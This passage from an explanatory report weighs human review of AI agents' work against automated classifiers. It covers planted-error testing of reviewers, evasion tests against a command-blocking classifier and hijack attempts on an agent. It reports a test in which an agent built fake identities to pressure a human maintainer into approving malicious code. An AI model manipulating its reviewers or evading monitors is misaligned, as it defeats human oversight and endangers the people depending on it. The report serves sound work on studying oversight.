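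The team also records how many answers each reviewer had already handled that day, to learn whether reviewers do worse when they are busy. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share of planted errors caught, from 70% on quiet days to 50% on busy ones, the team needs about 93 planted errors for each kind of day, or roughly 19 weeks of testing. Detecting a fall to 60% would take about 356 for each.

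These calculations treat every planted error as an independent test, but results from the same reviewer tend to be similar, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger. Each reviewer also sees far too few planted errors to be graded individually. A reviewer who catches six out of ten could have a true rate as low as 31% or as high as 83%.

Planting errors should also keep reviewers more alert, because they encounter errors more often. If real errors occur once in 1,000 outputs, planting one in every 100 makes errors about 11 times as common. But the measured detection rate then applies to reviewers who know they may be tested, and it will probably fall if the tests stop.

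### Whether to strengthen human review or replace it

Some evidence supports handing much of the checking to software. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier blocked far more of the dangerous commands than the testers did, and the redesigned triage system missed few attack alerts at little cost. Software can also check every output at any hour.

Tony Garcia, security chief at the technology company Infineo, says in TechTarget's *The human in the loop is falling asleep* (2026) that AI produces more work than people can inspect. He is building agents that use different models to review other agents and pick out what needs a person's attention. The same article describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which an agent created fake online identities and tried to persuade a human maintainer to approve malicious code. The attempt failed, but it shows that an agent can target the reviewer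 as well as the code.

Attackers also try to evade automated checks. When Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested Anthropic's classifier with synthetic examples designed to evade it, the classifier missed 12% of them. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, it missed 7%. In another outside evaluation, none of 720 attempts to hijack Claude in auto mode succeeded. But only about 0.09% succeeded against Claude without the classifier, so this evaluation could provide little evidence that the classifier helps.

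Reviewers do much better when their conditions improve, which is the best evidence for strengthening human review. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers caught many more unsafe requests when the prompt gave them better information. In Shaw and Nave's puzzles, people rejected twice as much wrong advice when they got pay and feedback. A person can also know things no tool has access to, such as what a colleague meant by "old branches". Courts hold the person who signs a filing responsible for it, whatever software checked it first.

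A human check is most useful when people catch the errors that software misses. Anthropic's testers caught almost none of the commands that the classifier let through, but human code reviewers caught some bugs that the best review agent missed. The code reviewers may have done better because they knew their projects and had time to read.

The two sides agree more than they appear to. Garcia would keep people responsible for consequential or irreversible decisions, and Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Few people would defend making someone answer a hundred identical prompts a day. The harder cases are in between, such as dismissing an alert or merging an ordinary code change. Each of these decisions is minor, but one mistake in thousands can be serious.

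Anthropic's experiment compared software with human review under poor conditions, in which testers saw raw commands during long sessions. None of the studies described here made the comparison under good conditions, where engineers review a few important changes with enough time and direct evidence from the system, and an automated check is tested on the same planted errors. Such an experiment should also record which errors each missed, because a reviewer who catches fewer errors is still worth paying for if they catch ones the software misses.
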